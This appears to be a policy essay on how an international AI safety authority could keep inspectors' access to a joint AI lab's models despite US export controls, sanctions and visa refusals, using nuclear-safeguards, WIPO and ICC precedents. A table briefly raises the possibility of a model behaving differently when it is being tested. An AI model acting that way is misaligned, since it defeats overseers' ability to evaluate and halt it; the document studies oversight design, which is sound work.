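The inspectors do not see inside the centrifuges. Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal design of the rotors, bearings and housings. The reference photographs, which reveal sensitive details, stay at the plant in a container that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed, so neither can open it without the other noticing. The IAEA's design guide recommends the same arrangement for other sensitive design information. It also notes that a state may draw a special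 accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without watching the step itself.

The limit on visits makes it harder to catch a violation in time. The IAEA aims to detect the production and diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month. Suppose a plant uses a forbidden pipe arrangement for 30 days, inspectors come at random times, and any visit during those days would expose it. The chance of at least one visit in that period is about 28% with 4 visits a year and about 68% with 14. The real odds of detection are better, because the cloth samples can pick up traces left before the visit, and inspectors also check the uranium entering and leaving the plant.

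*The development and experience of safeguards* (1987) reports that inspections at the Dutch and German plants became efficient after the compromise, but that experts still disagreed about whether instruments could give quick and reliable measurements in the cascade halls. The owners had nonetheless accepted that foreigners would enter those halls, after resisting this for years.

### Covering things up without hiding the answer

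The IAEA extended this approach in 1997 with its model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. It lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Countries worried that these visits would expose more secrets, so Article 7 lets them ask for "managed access".

Under managed access, a host may restrict what inspectors see to protect proprietary information, keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security requirements. For example, if an inspector is checking a workshop for undeclared uranium, the host could cover a machine and switch off the computer screens but let her wipe the surfaces and take radiation readings. The restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a cover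 prevents the inspector from answering her question, the host has to offer another way to answer it.

In return, the IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" that it learns about, according to Britain's protocol (UK government, 2024). The protocol also limits the frequency and intensity of inspections to the minimum needed.

The United States reserved a much stronger right. Its Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009, does not apply where it would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides when this exclusion applies. It may also use managed access for these activities, but it doesn't have to.

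Under managed access the inspector can still expect an answer, but the exclusion lets the host refuse. This does limited harm in the nuclear case because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to keep them, so inspectors there are not trying to find out whether it has a bomb. The same exclusion would do far more damage at a jointly run AI lab, because it would probably cover the most capable models.

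### Refusing an inspector by name

A country can also object to individual inspectors. Most countries without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement based on the IAEA document INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 of that document requires the agency to get a country's consent to each inspector it assigns there. The country can object when the agency proposes an inspector or at any later time, without giving a reason, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

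Iran used this power in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, according to *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023). The inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, as *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (Al-Monitor, 2023) reported.

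Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. He asked Iran to reconsider. Three days later the four governments that Iran had blamed objected in the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office. Another *Joint Statement*, delivered to the agency's board and published on the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' website, complained that Iran was also denying visas to agency officials.

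None of this brought the inspectors back quickly. In November 2023 Grossi still called their exclusion a "very serious blow" (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). A year later Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, but did not accept them. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the dispute grew far beyond individual inspectors.

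The 2023 case shows how a host can weaken an inspectorate without expelling it. Iran could truthfully say that it still allowed IAEA inspections. But an inspector who has spent years in enrichment plants will notice things that her replacement misses, and a rule can guarantee a replacement without ensuring that the new inspector is as good.

The safety authority would be more vulnerable than the IAEA to a host state's power to reject individual inspectors. The IAEA has many inspectors, and other people in Vienna decide what to do about their findings. The authority's members both inspect the lab and vote on a halt. If its charter gave the host this power, vacancies could leave the authority short of five votes, and a replacement could still be learning how the lab works when the vote came.

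### How far the comparison carries

The centrifuge compromise worked because the inspectors' main question was narrow. They wanted to know whether a plant was making material it had not declared, and they could find out from the pipes without opening the machines, which held most of the secret technology.

Some questions about an AI lab are similar. An overseer could check whether the lab was testing the same weights it planned to release by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so she could learn whether two files matched without reading either. The table gives a rough judgement for five questions an overseer might ask.

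| Question | Can she answer it without studying the technology? |
|---|---|
| Is the lab testing the weights it plans to release? | Yes, if she can trust the hashes |
| Is the lab running a large undeclared training run? | Often, from electricity use and activity on the chips |
| Has the lab obeyed an order to halt? | Mostly, from the same measurements |
| Can the model help somebody build a weapon? | Partly, by prompting it, though a thorough test may require fine-tuning |
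| Does the model behave differently when it is being tested? | Probably not with much confidence |

To answer the last question, the overseer might need to examine the model's internal activations, its training data and the code that trained it. These can also reveal how the lab builds its models, so a strict form of managed access would hide the evidence she needs along with the lab's sensitive information.

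A centrifuge operator generally knows whether its plant is making highly enriched uranium, and the inspector checks whether its declaration is true. An AI developer, however, can honestly report that its model is safe and be wrong. Its overseers would have to look for dangers the developer had missed, which takes more freedom to explore than checking a declaration does. AI also has no accepted measurement like the 20% enrichment threshold, where a single reading shows that something is wrong.

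The political bargain would also be harder to repeat. The six centrifuge countries accepted the same rules for their own plants, so each could expect its rivals to be open to inspection too. If several states shared one lab in California, only the United States would be admitting inspectors on its own soil, so it would have less reason to accept a risk to its technology unless it got something else in return.

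The OPCW permission is probably a closer precedent for the last two questions in the table because it lets foreigners learn controlled technology during an inspection, though only for a particular site and purpose. A chemical inspector usually wants to know what a plant makes and where the chemicals go, while an AI overseer might have to understand a new training method well enough to argue with its inventors.

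Even remote checks might require some access. Gordon and colleagues warned that, for several of their least intrusive strategies, inspectors might still have to go inside at times to confirm the assumptions behind those checks. At an AI lab, someone would similarly have to confirm that the hash came from the right file, which would probably require seeing some of the lab's code and servers.

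## Would treaty immunities override the host state's export controls?

The United States wrote export permissions for nuclear and chemical inspectors by name. An authority set up by treaty might hope that it does not need one, because international organisations usually have privileges and immunities. These are legal protections that stop a member state from controlling an organisation through its courts, police or tax office. The argument for exemption goes like this:

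1. The authority is an international organisation.
2. Its treaty frees it from export restrictions on things for its official use.
3. The host state therefore cannot use export controls to keep the authority's staff away from the lab's models.

The member states can make the first premise true by drafting the treaty that way. The second depends on the wording of the exemption. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the lab, not the authority, has to get the licence.

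### What the UN's exemption covers

The obvious model for such a treaty is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Its preamble cites Article 105 of the UN Charter, which grants the organisation the immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes" (United Nations, 1946). Section 7 exempts the UN from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" for articles it imports or exports for its official use (reprinted in a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand).

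The Convention protects only the UN. A separate 1947 convention covers the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, but the United States never joined it. The authority in California would need its own clause. Suppose the member states copied section 7 word for word.

The copied clause would fit the authority's needs badly. An "article" is normally a physical thing, and the drafters in 1946 probably had typewriters and cars in mind. The term would cover a server on its way to the authority's office but not an engineer's explanation of a training method. Model weights on a disk are harder to classify, since the disk is an article and the weights are information.

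The clause also covers only what the organisation itself imports or exports. When the lab shows its training code to the British member in California, the lab is the exporter and nothing crosses a border. So the exemption would not cover deemed exports, which are the main problem for overseers who work at the lab.

The authority's lawyers could reply that section 7 should be read in light of Article 105. They could argue that overseers cannot do their job if they cannot see the model, so an exemption that covers only office equipment would defeat the treaty's purpose. An international arbitrator might find this persuasive. But the 1946 Convention lists the UN's protections one by one, and a general statement of purpose is a weak basis for adding one that the drafters left out.

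### Where immunity would help

Discussing controlled code can itself count as an export, so immunity would make it safer for members to discuss the code with each other. Section 18 of the 1946 Convention, reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975), protects UN officials from legal process for what they say, write or do in their official capacity. With the same protection, the British member could explain the code to the French official without risking prosecution.

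If the lab knew that the British member would pass the code to somebody who needed a licence, BIS could still treat the lab as part of the violation, and could also refuse the lab's next application.

The table assumes that the authority has the same immunities as the UN and that the code needs a licence for every foreign country.

| Event | Would the immunities help? |
|---|---|
| The lab shows training code to the British member | No, because the lab needs the licence and has no immunity |
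| She explains the code to the French official | Yes, against prosecution, if this was official business |
| The authority ships its own laptop to Paris | Probably for the laptop, less clearly for the code on it |
| US agents want to search the authority's servers | Yes, because its property and archives are protected |
| The lab declines to show anybody the weights | No, because immunity includes no right to receive them |

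Immunity is therefore most useful once the authority already has the information. It does much less to help the authority get it.

### The American statute is narrower

The United States also has a general law on such immunities, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. According to Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 288*, the Act covers only organisations that the United States takes part in under a treaty or an act of Congress and that the President has designated by executive order. A treaty body with an office in California would have no protection under the Act until the President designated it.

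The Act, as published by GovInfo, gives an organisation the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. It also makes the organisation's property immune from search and its archives inviolable, and gives relief from customs duties and taxes on imports. It has no counterpart to the UN's exemption from export restrictions, so an authority that relied on the Act alone could not claim one, even for its laptops.

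The Act lets the President withhold, limit or withdraw an organisation's privileges by executive order. This makes it a poor safeguard against the host government, because a President who wanted the overseers out could first remove the immunities that protected them.

### The lab still needs a licence

An immunity protects its holder from legal action by a government, but it does not protect everyone who deals with the holder. A diplomat's immunity from prosecution does not allow a garage to sell her a car with illegal brakes. Similarly, the authority's immunity would not allow the lab to release controlled technology without a licence.

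A settlement in October 2026 shows that BIS can cut off a foreign recipient by putting pressure on its supplier, without acting against the recipient itself. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains that some of them concerned automatic updates for a customer that BIS had added to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American items. The software fell into EAR99, the residual class for ordinary items, or Lambda believed that it did. The customers had no immunity, so the settlement does not test whether a treaty could change the outcome.

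Even if a treaty clearly exempted the authority from every export restriction, including those on technology and deemed exports, the lab could still lawfully refuse to show the authority's members anything. The exemption would allow the lab to share everything but would not oblige it to. The authority would need a separate right to demand access, and the lab would need a matching duty to provide it.

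The authority could argue that a host state that promised to let it inspect models breaks that promise by threatening to punish the lab for cooperating. This is a good argument in international law, because a state generally cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty. The other member states could protest or go to arbitration, but an American judge might not act on the argument.

### How US courts rank a treaty against a statute

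Under the US Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress are both "the supreme Law of the Land", and neither automatically outranks the other. A court deciding between the authority's treaty and the Export Control Reform Act would have to settle three things.

**Can a court enforce the treaty?** Some treaties take effect in American courts directly, while others need Congress to pass a law first. This distinction mattered in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the police had not told him that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. The US Supreme Court accepted that this ruling created an international obligation, but held that judges could not enforce it because the treaties behind it were not directly effective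 and Congress had passed no law to carry it out. The Court also held that President George W. Bush had no power to order state courts to comply, as he had done, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

In the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the Supreme Court read this wording as a promise of future action by governments. Courts could read a treaty in which the United States "undertakes to facilitate" access to models the same way. A clause that the authority "shall be exempt" from export controls would be more likely to take effect directly. In *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York held that the 1946 Convention takes effect directly, so the UN could rely on its immunity from lawsuits.

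If a directly effective treaty and a statute cannot be reconciled, American courts follow the more recent one, as the Supreme Court did in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), a dispute about duties on sugar from the Dominican Republic. The United States joined the 1946 Convention in 1970, so the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would prevail over it in a conflict. A new treaty for the authority, if directly effective, would prevail over the 2018 Act. BIS could not change that by issuing a letter in 2028, because a letter is not an act of Congress. Congress could change it by passing a new law, perhaps as a short provision in an annual defence bill. The United States would then be in breach of the treaty, but its courts would apply the statute.

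Courts try to read statutes so that they do not put the country in breach of its treaties. A federal judge did this in *United States v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (1988). In 1987 Congress had made it illegal for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to keep an office in the United States, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", and the government sued to close the PLO's observer mission at the UN in New York. However, the UN Headquarters Agreement required the United States to let the UN's invitees reach its headquarters, and four decades of practice supported the mission's right to be there. The judge held that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to override the Agreement, so the ban did not apply to the mission. The government did not appeal.

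The authority could make a similar argument. Nothing in the 2018 Act suggests that Congress meant to override the immunities of international organisations, and a judge could conclude that BIS must use its powers consistently with the treaty. But the Act's definition of foreign persons includes international organisations, so Congress evidently expected export controls to reach at least some transactions with them. Both points can be true if the Act applies to international organisations in general, except where a particular treaty clearly exempts one.

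The PLO case is also less encouraging than it looks, because the Agreement dealt directly with access to the UN, while a clause about "articles" would not mention access to code. In 1988 the government was also the side seeking a court order, so the mission would stay open unless the government won. BIS would not need an order against the authority. It could tell the lab that the lab needed a licence, and the overseers would stay locked out until somebody persuaded a judge to intervene.

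### Computers for North Korea and Iran

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is a UN agency in Geneva that deals with patents and copyright. It sent computers and other equipment to North Korea and Iran as technical assistance, and drew heavy criticism when this became known in 2012. Its director general, Francis Gurry, announced that WIPO would send no more technology to any country and commissioned an outside review, WIPO's *Technical Assistance Provided to Countries Subject to United Nations Sanctions* (2012).

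Gurry gave the reviewers three weeks to determine whether the shipments fitted the programmes that WIPO's members had approved and complied with UN sanctions. The reviewers were Stig Edqvist, a Swedish detective, and John Barker, an American lawyer who had worked on export controls at the State Department. Fox News' *U.N. shipment of high tech to North Korea, Iran unjustified and unfathomable* reports that they went considerably beyond those questions, especially in examining what US law required. They seem to have accepted that US export law did not bind WIPO itself, but they objected that WIPO had sent equipment that its member states could not have sent under their own laws.

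The reviewers thought the shipments could have violated UN sanctions, depending on how one read the Security Council's wording, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet that called the findings damning. Later that month, the Security Council's sanctions committees found no violation in the shipments to North Korea (Intellectual Property Watch, *UN Sanctions Committee Finds No Violation In WIPO Shipments To North Korea*, 2012) and cleared those to Iran (Intellectual Property Watch, *UN Clears WIPO Shipments To Iran*, 2012). Both committees told WIPO that it should have consulted them earlier.

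WIPO acted as if national export laws did not apply to it, and no court contradicted it. That gives some support to the view that an international organisation can be exempt from those laws. But it does not help the authority much, because WIPO was sending equipment to others, while the authority would be asking an American company for technology.

WIPO also changed its behaviour without a court order, announcing that managers now had to get clearance from its lawyers before working in any country under UN sanctions. The United States wanted more, including monthly, quarterly and annual reviews of assistance to those countries, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued*. Member states pay for an organisation and choose its head, so they can put pressure on it even where its immunity is complete.

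### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The case is evidence of what happens to an international organisation when a government controls its suppliers. It is weak evidence of how American judges would treat a treaty the United States had signed, because the United States is not a member of the court and never agreed to the immunities in its treaty.

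In February 2025 President Trump signed an order that allowed sanctions on people involved in ICC cases against Americans and citizens of certain allies, including Israel. The government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and later several judges and deputy prosecutors. In August 2026 OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, also sanctioned the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane (*International Criminal Court-related Designations*, 2026).

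The sanctions made ordinary technology hard to use. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* collects several accounts:

- Khan reported losing access to his Microsoft email account at work.
- Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, said that banks in the Netherlands and Canada had cancelled her credit cards. She also began to lose access to services from Amazon and Google.
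- Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said he could not use any Visa or Mastercard card and had lost most digital services. He could not order online if an American intermediary was involved.

Canada, France and Japan are all US allies, so citizenship of an allied country did not protect these officials. Most of the evidence is their own testimony, but it is specific, and the restrictions they describe are what one would expect when American companies are forbidden to serve them.

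Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court. Its denial and Khan's version can both be true, because the company could have kept serving the ICC while one sanctioned official lost his account. The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* reported that Microsoft later ended its work with the court altogether. That claim comes from one defence lawyer, via the Russian state news agency TASS, and is weak evidence unless confirmed.

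On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that Americans may no longer supply the court with money, goods or services unless an exemption or licence applies. The Treasury issued four general licences the same day, and Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) reproduces their titles. The broadest licence allows existing contracts, rent, salaries and member states' contributions to continue until 7 April 2027. Others cover pensions and certain detainees.

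General Licence 14 has no end date and covers email, business software, cybersecurity and cloud storage. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, saw it as an attempt to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology, according to Cybernews. But the licence does not authorise exports that US export control law restricts, and it does not cover officials the government has sanctioned individually.

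A licence on those terms would be almost useless to the safety authority. If the United States sanctioned the authority and issued the same licence, an American company could keep running the authority's email. But the lab would still need a separate export licence to show the authority's members controlled code, and it could provide nothing to a member whom the government had sanctioned by name.

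The court's members have not yet found a way to avoid the effects of the sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that eight governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, objected jointly. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, has discussed using the EU's blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. The statute might help with European banks, but it cannot make an American company supply software.

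*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the court's 125 member states planned to discuss how to delay or soften the US sanctions at their meeting in The Hague on 30 November. They had moved the meeting from New York because sanctioned officials might not have been able to attend. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that banking was the most urgent problem, that one option was for the European Central Bank to handle the court's money, and that a solution was sought by mid-February.

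Diplomats have also discussed concessions, including an end to the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. The State Department has said it may adjust the April deadline if the members make "meaningful progress" on US concerns. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six-month permission an ultimatum. A government that controlled the authority's access to models could similarly offer to restore access if the authority accepted a narrower power to halt the lab.

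## What arrangements would protect the authority's access?

The other member states would have the most bargaining power before they built the lab, while they could still put it in another country. Once the models were in California, the United States could ask for concessions in return for access. The member states would therefore need to agree on the overseers' access at the start, but the published proposals for joint AI labs contain few provisions they could copy.

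### What the proposals for joint labs leave out

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would face background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for breaking their confidentiality agreements. Imprisoning them would require a country's criminal law, but the paper does not specify which country's. It also does not discuss whether the host's law could keep the lab's own staff away from its models. It mentions export controls only as a way to keep chips from outsiders.

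Hausenloy and his co-authors recognise that international representation may conflict with security. They suggest letting many countries join while only a few take part in the most advanced research. Overseers from the other countries would then be unable to inspect the models that matter most. *Taking control* (2023), which also describes MAGIC, adds security clearances and strict access policies.

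Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. It builds on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which drew on the organisation that ran a global satellite network. Under the treaty, the United States would have 52% of the votes and half the data centres. To stop the United States from seizing the project, the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

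These protections are designed for a host that takes the model for itself, and they fit less well if the host leaves the lab running but shuts out the overseers. The proposal does not address the host's export law, the nationality of staff or what inspectors may see. It also does not list a halt to training among the decisions that need more than a simple majority, so the United States might be able to vote down a halt alone.

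Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, pay more attention to staff. They note that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, chose to restrict hiring by nationality, and argue that doing the same would be too damaging for a European AI lab. But they would reserve the most sensitive models for full member countries and use security clearances to control access. The lab could therefore hire a foreign expert but deny them access to its most sensitive models. Two independent boards would audit and advise the lab, while representatives of the member countries would keep ultimate control.

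Other proposals differ on who should take part. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized powers build a lab without the United States or China and rely as little as possible on computers in non-member states. That reduces the danger from non-members, but the member hosting the lab would still have its own laws. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China back one lab together. If it were in California, its Chinese overseers would be the most likely to be denied access under US export rules. Brundage acknowledges that *My recent lecture at Berkeley* does not specify the member countries or the lab's institutional status.

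The member states would have to work out most of the protections themselves. Six arrangements seem worth considering.

### A licence exception that names the authority

BIS could add the authority to License Exception GOV, a standing permission that already covers some international inspectors. The provision for chemical weapons inspectors is the one to copy, because it covers technology that inspectors see or hear about during an inspection. The new provision would cover the weights, training code and test results of every model at the lab, and let the authority's members discuss them with each other in any country.

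BIS could do this without Congress, and possibly quickly. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees two weeks after its June 2026 order against Anthropic. But the exemption followed concessions, as Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the models' risks, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

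The United States would no longer be able to review each member before she saw the technology. It could still withdraw the exception, which is the main reason to doubt this arrangement. Licence exceptions also generally don't lift end-use rules, such as the one Lutnick cited in the June letter. BIS could write an exemption from those rules into the exception, but it could remove that too.

Still, if BIS put training code on the control list, the exception would let a new member begin work at once, when she might otherwise wait two months for a licence.

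### A treaty clause backed by a statute

An act of Congress would be harder for an official to undo. The treaty would require the United States to let the lab show its models to the authority, and the act would remove any licence requirement that prevented this, whether under the EAR, the arms rules or sanctions law.

The act should also require the lab to grant access. An official who privately asked the lab to refuse would then be asking it to break the law. Chatham House similarly says that leading labs have voluntarily promised to open their models to selected safety researchers, but that the value of these promises is unclear without regulation behind them. The act should also let the authority sue, and should set a short deadline for the court, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary review.

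This arrangement would require the United States to give up much more control than an exception would. Commerce could no longer exclude the overseers by letter, and the President could not exclude them by sanctioning them.

Congress could still repeal the act, and American courts would follow the repeal even if it broke the treaty. But unlike a letter barring access, which needs only one official's signature, repeal requires a public vote in both houses, so the other governments would at least have time to respond.

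Getting the act passed may be harder. The Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate even though it would tighten control over foreigners' access. A bill that loosened control for a few foreign officials would probably have less support. The other states' best response is to withhold their money until Congress passes the act.

### Clearance before appointment

Under one arrangement, the United States would vet each nominee before she joined the authority, with a deadline of, for example, 60 days. Once cleared, she would have a visa and access to the models for her whole term. The United States could reconsider her clearance only if it found new evidence about her personally. Every member would also have a cleared alternate who could take over her seat.

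Alternates help a lot if members lose access for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of the five foreign members has a 20% chance of lacking access on the day of a vote. The chance that three or more lack access, which would make a halt impossible, is about 6%. If each member has an alternate with the same 20% chance, both lack access 4% of the time, and the chance that three or more seats are empty falls to about 0.06%.

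These percentages are invented and assume that the exclusions are independent. A letter like the one in June would exclude all five members and all their foreign alternates at once. So alternates protect the authority against a lost visa application or a slow background check, but not against a deliberate policy.

The United States would give up the power to reject a serving overseer without stating a reason, a power Iran used against IAEA inspectors in 2023. Other states might worry that the host could use vetting to reject demanding candidates and so choose its own overseers. They could limit the host to two rejections per seat and let an independent panel decide on the third nominee. The host might still reject the two best candidates, but it could not keep the seat empty.

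The vetting would also have to suit people who openly work for foreign governments. Nobody expects a Chinese official to be loyal to the United States, so vetters should assess whether a member is likely to break the rules on handling secrets.

### Supervised work at the lab

The host state worries partly about what an overseer might take away. To address this, the lab could give overseers a secure room connected to its servers, where they could run tests, fine-tune the model, examine its activations and read the training code. The weights and any recordings of activations would stay on the servers.

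MIRI's *Summary* of a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence has a similar provision. Anyone training a large model must give the agreement's monitoring body "logged and supervised access" to the data, for instance by letting the body's staff review the data in person at the secure training site. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

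A guarded reading room is probably the easiest arrangement to negotiate, because the United States would give up very little. It would still require a licence or exception under the deemed export rule, since reading controlled code under guard is still a release, but the guard would give BIS a better reason to grant one.

The overseers would worry that the lab could show them a safer model than the one it is training. To make this harder, they could choose the tests, bring their own software and have the authority's engineer check hashes of the weights in the server room. The lab's logs could stay on site under two seals, one belonging to the lab and one to the authority, much as centrifuge plants store sensitive photographs.

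### A second copy in another member state

The lab could also send every checkpoint to a data centre outside the US, for example in London. A member who lost her US visa could continue testing there. If the lab gave in to an informal request, it could not take back the copies it had already sent.

The lab would have to send its copies of the weights before a dispute began, because a letter from BIS could block the next shipment as soon as it arrived. BIS could not switch off a copy already in London, though it might punish people there who showed the weights to a national of a third country.

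The United States would give up its exclusive hold on the model, which is the largest concession of the six. It could reasonably object that a second copy gives thieves another target and that another government might misuse such a powerful model.

Encryption can reduce both dangers. Forethought's plan would allow the weights to be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founding members agreed, which with nine founders means six. A standard method is to pick a random polynomial *f* of degree five, using arithmetic in a finite field, such that *f*(0) is the secret key. Country *i* receives the value *f*(*i*). Any six values determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while five values are consistent with every possible key. Six of the other eight founders could therefore open the copy without American consent, but no government could open it alone.

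To test their copy of the model, the overseers in London would have to decrypt it on a computer, and thieves could steal it from there. The copy would also go out of date. If the lab sent a checkpoint every week, the overseers would be at most a week behind when a dispute began, but a month later they would be studying a model quite different from the one in California. They also couldn't tell from the weights why the engineers had changed the training method.

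### A rule that the project stops

The previous arrangements are meant to keep the members' access open, while a stopping rule would discourage anyone from shutting them out. The lab would need a new authorisation from the authority every week to keep training a model or to release a new model, and it could not get that authorisation while too many members lacked access.

MIRI's draft agreement also lets large training runs continue only if both American and Chinese inspectors on site approve. At the California lab, where work otherwise continues by default, a stopping rule would allow the exclusion of overseers to halt work without a vote.

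The United States would agree not to run the project without its overseers. It might order the lab to ignore this rule, so someone else would need a way to enforce it. Forethought's kill switches could do this, although technicians in California might be able to disconnect them. If half the data centres were abroad, the other states could at least shut those down.

But under a strict stopping rule, a host could halt the joint project by excluding one inspector. The United States might want to do that, because its private AI companies compete with the joint lab. Delaying an inspector's visa would be an easy way to help them, and the motive would be hard to prove.

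The rule should therefore depend on how many members have access. If training stopped only when fewer than six members had been able to inspect the model for the past 72 hours, excluding one member would not stop it. The United States would have to exclude two members and both their alternates. The stop should also leave existing services and safety tests running, so that an exclusion does less damage.

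A host could still stop the project by sending a letter that covered all foreigners. But it can already close a lab on its own soil, for instance by ordering it to shut or cutting off its electricity. The stopping rule gives it an easier method, which the other states could make less attractive. If the host caused the stop, it would keep paying its share of the costs, and after 30 days the others could open the second copy and continue the work abroad. The host would then gain much less from excluding the overseers, provided the others had enough chips.

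Other governments could abuse the rule too. France, for example, might recall its official and claim that she had lost access, to gain time to catch up with the lab's research. Only exclusions caused by the host or the lab should count.

An easier alternative is to count only the members who still have access. If a halt needed five-sevenths of them, rounded up, three votes out of four would be enough. If each member votes to halt a dangerous model with probability 0.8, as assumed earlier, the chance of a halt with four members would be 82% instead of zero. But after a letter like the one in June, the US citizen and the Chinese-born permanent resident would make the decision, and both live in the host state.

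### The arrangements compared

The table shows how well each arrangement, on its own, would protect against four ways of excluding a member from the lab in California, assuming the states have written it as described above.

| Arrangement | New published rule | Letter to the lab | Informal request | Visa refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence exception | Protects her unless BIS also changes the exception | Protects her only if the exception covers end-use rules and BIS leaves it in place | No protection | Lets the lab send her material abroad, but doesn't require it to |
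| Treaty clause and statute | Protects her until Congress changes the law | Protects her until Congress changes the law | Gives the lab a legal reason to refuse | Protects her only if the act also guarantees entry |
| Clearance before appointment | No protection | No protection | No protection | Guarantees her a visa, or her alternate steps in |
| Supervised work | Makes a licence easier to justify | Little protection | No protection | No protection, since she has to be there |
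| Second copy | Leaves her the copies already abroad, with some legal risk | Leaves her the copies already abroad, with some legal risk | Leaves her the copies already abroad | Lets her continue work in London |
| Stopping rule | Stops the project if fewer than six members keep access | Stops the project if fewer than six members keep access | Stops the project if the members notice | No effect until a second seat is empty |

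No single arrangement deals with all four. The best combination for the authority is probably a treaty clause with a statute, clearance before appointment and a stopping rule. The statute covers published rules and letters, and its duty to grant access gives the lab grounds to refuse an informal request. Clearance covers most visa problems. If the host finds another way to exclude the members, or breaks the law, the stopping rule takes effect.

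Supervised work belongs in the package mainly as a concession to the United States. The overseers would agree not to take weights out of the lab, and in return they would see everything inside it. A second copy of the weights would add real protection, but the United States is unlikely to accept one that is open for daily use. It is more likely to accept an encrypted copy that the other states could open only after a long interruption in access.

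If Congress refused to pass the statute, the authority could rely on the licence exception instead. BIS could then once again exclude the authority's members by letter, but the stopping rule would discourage it from doing so.

Even the full package would not protect the authority from a host willing to lose the project or take it over by force. The package might also fail if the lab admitted all seven members but gave them slow computers, incomplete documents and engineers who had learned to say little. All seven would still be counted as having access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Such a team might notice poor access sooner than overseers who visit the lab occasionally, but it would also depend on the lab for its information.

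### What an access clause could contain

The treaty and the statute should contain the same clause. If it were only in the treaty, the lab might have to either break its promise to the authority or commit a crime under US law. The time limits below are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Who is covered.** The clause covers every member of the authority, one alternate for each and the technical staff they choose, whatever their citizenship, birthplace or employer. It also covers the authority as an organisation. The host has 60 days to vet each person before she starts.

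2. **What they may see.** They may inspect any model the lab is training, has trained or uses internally, including the weights on the lab's servers, the training code, the data, the logs and all test results. They may question any engineer in private and discuss what they learn with each other in any country.

3. **What they may take away.** The weights and recordings of activations stay at the lab. Members may tell their governments whether a model is dangerous and why, but not how to build it.

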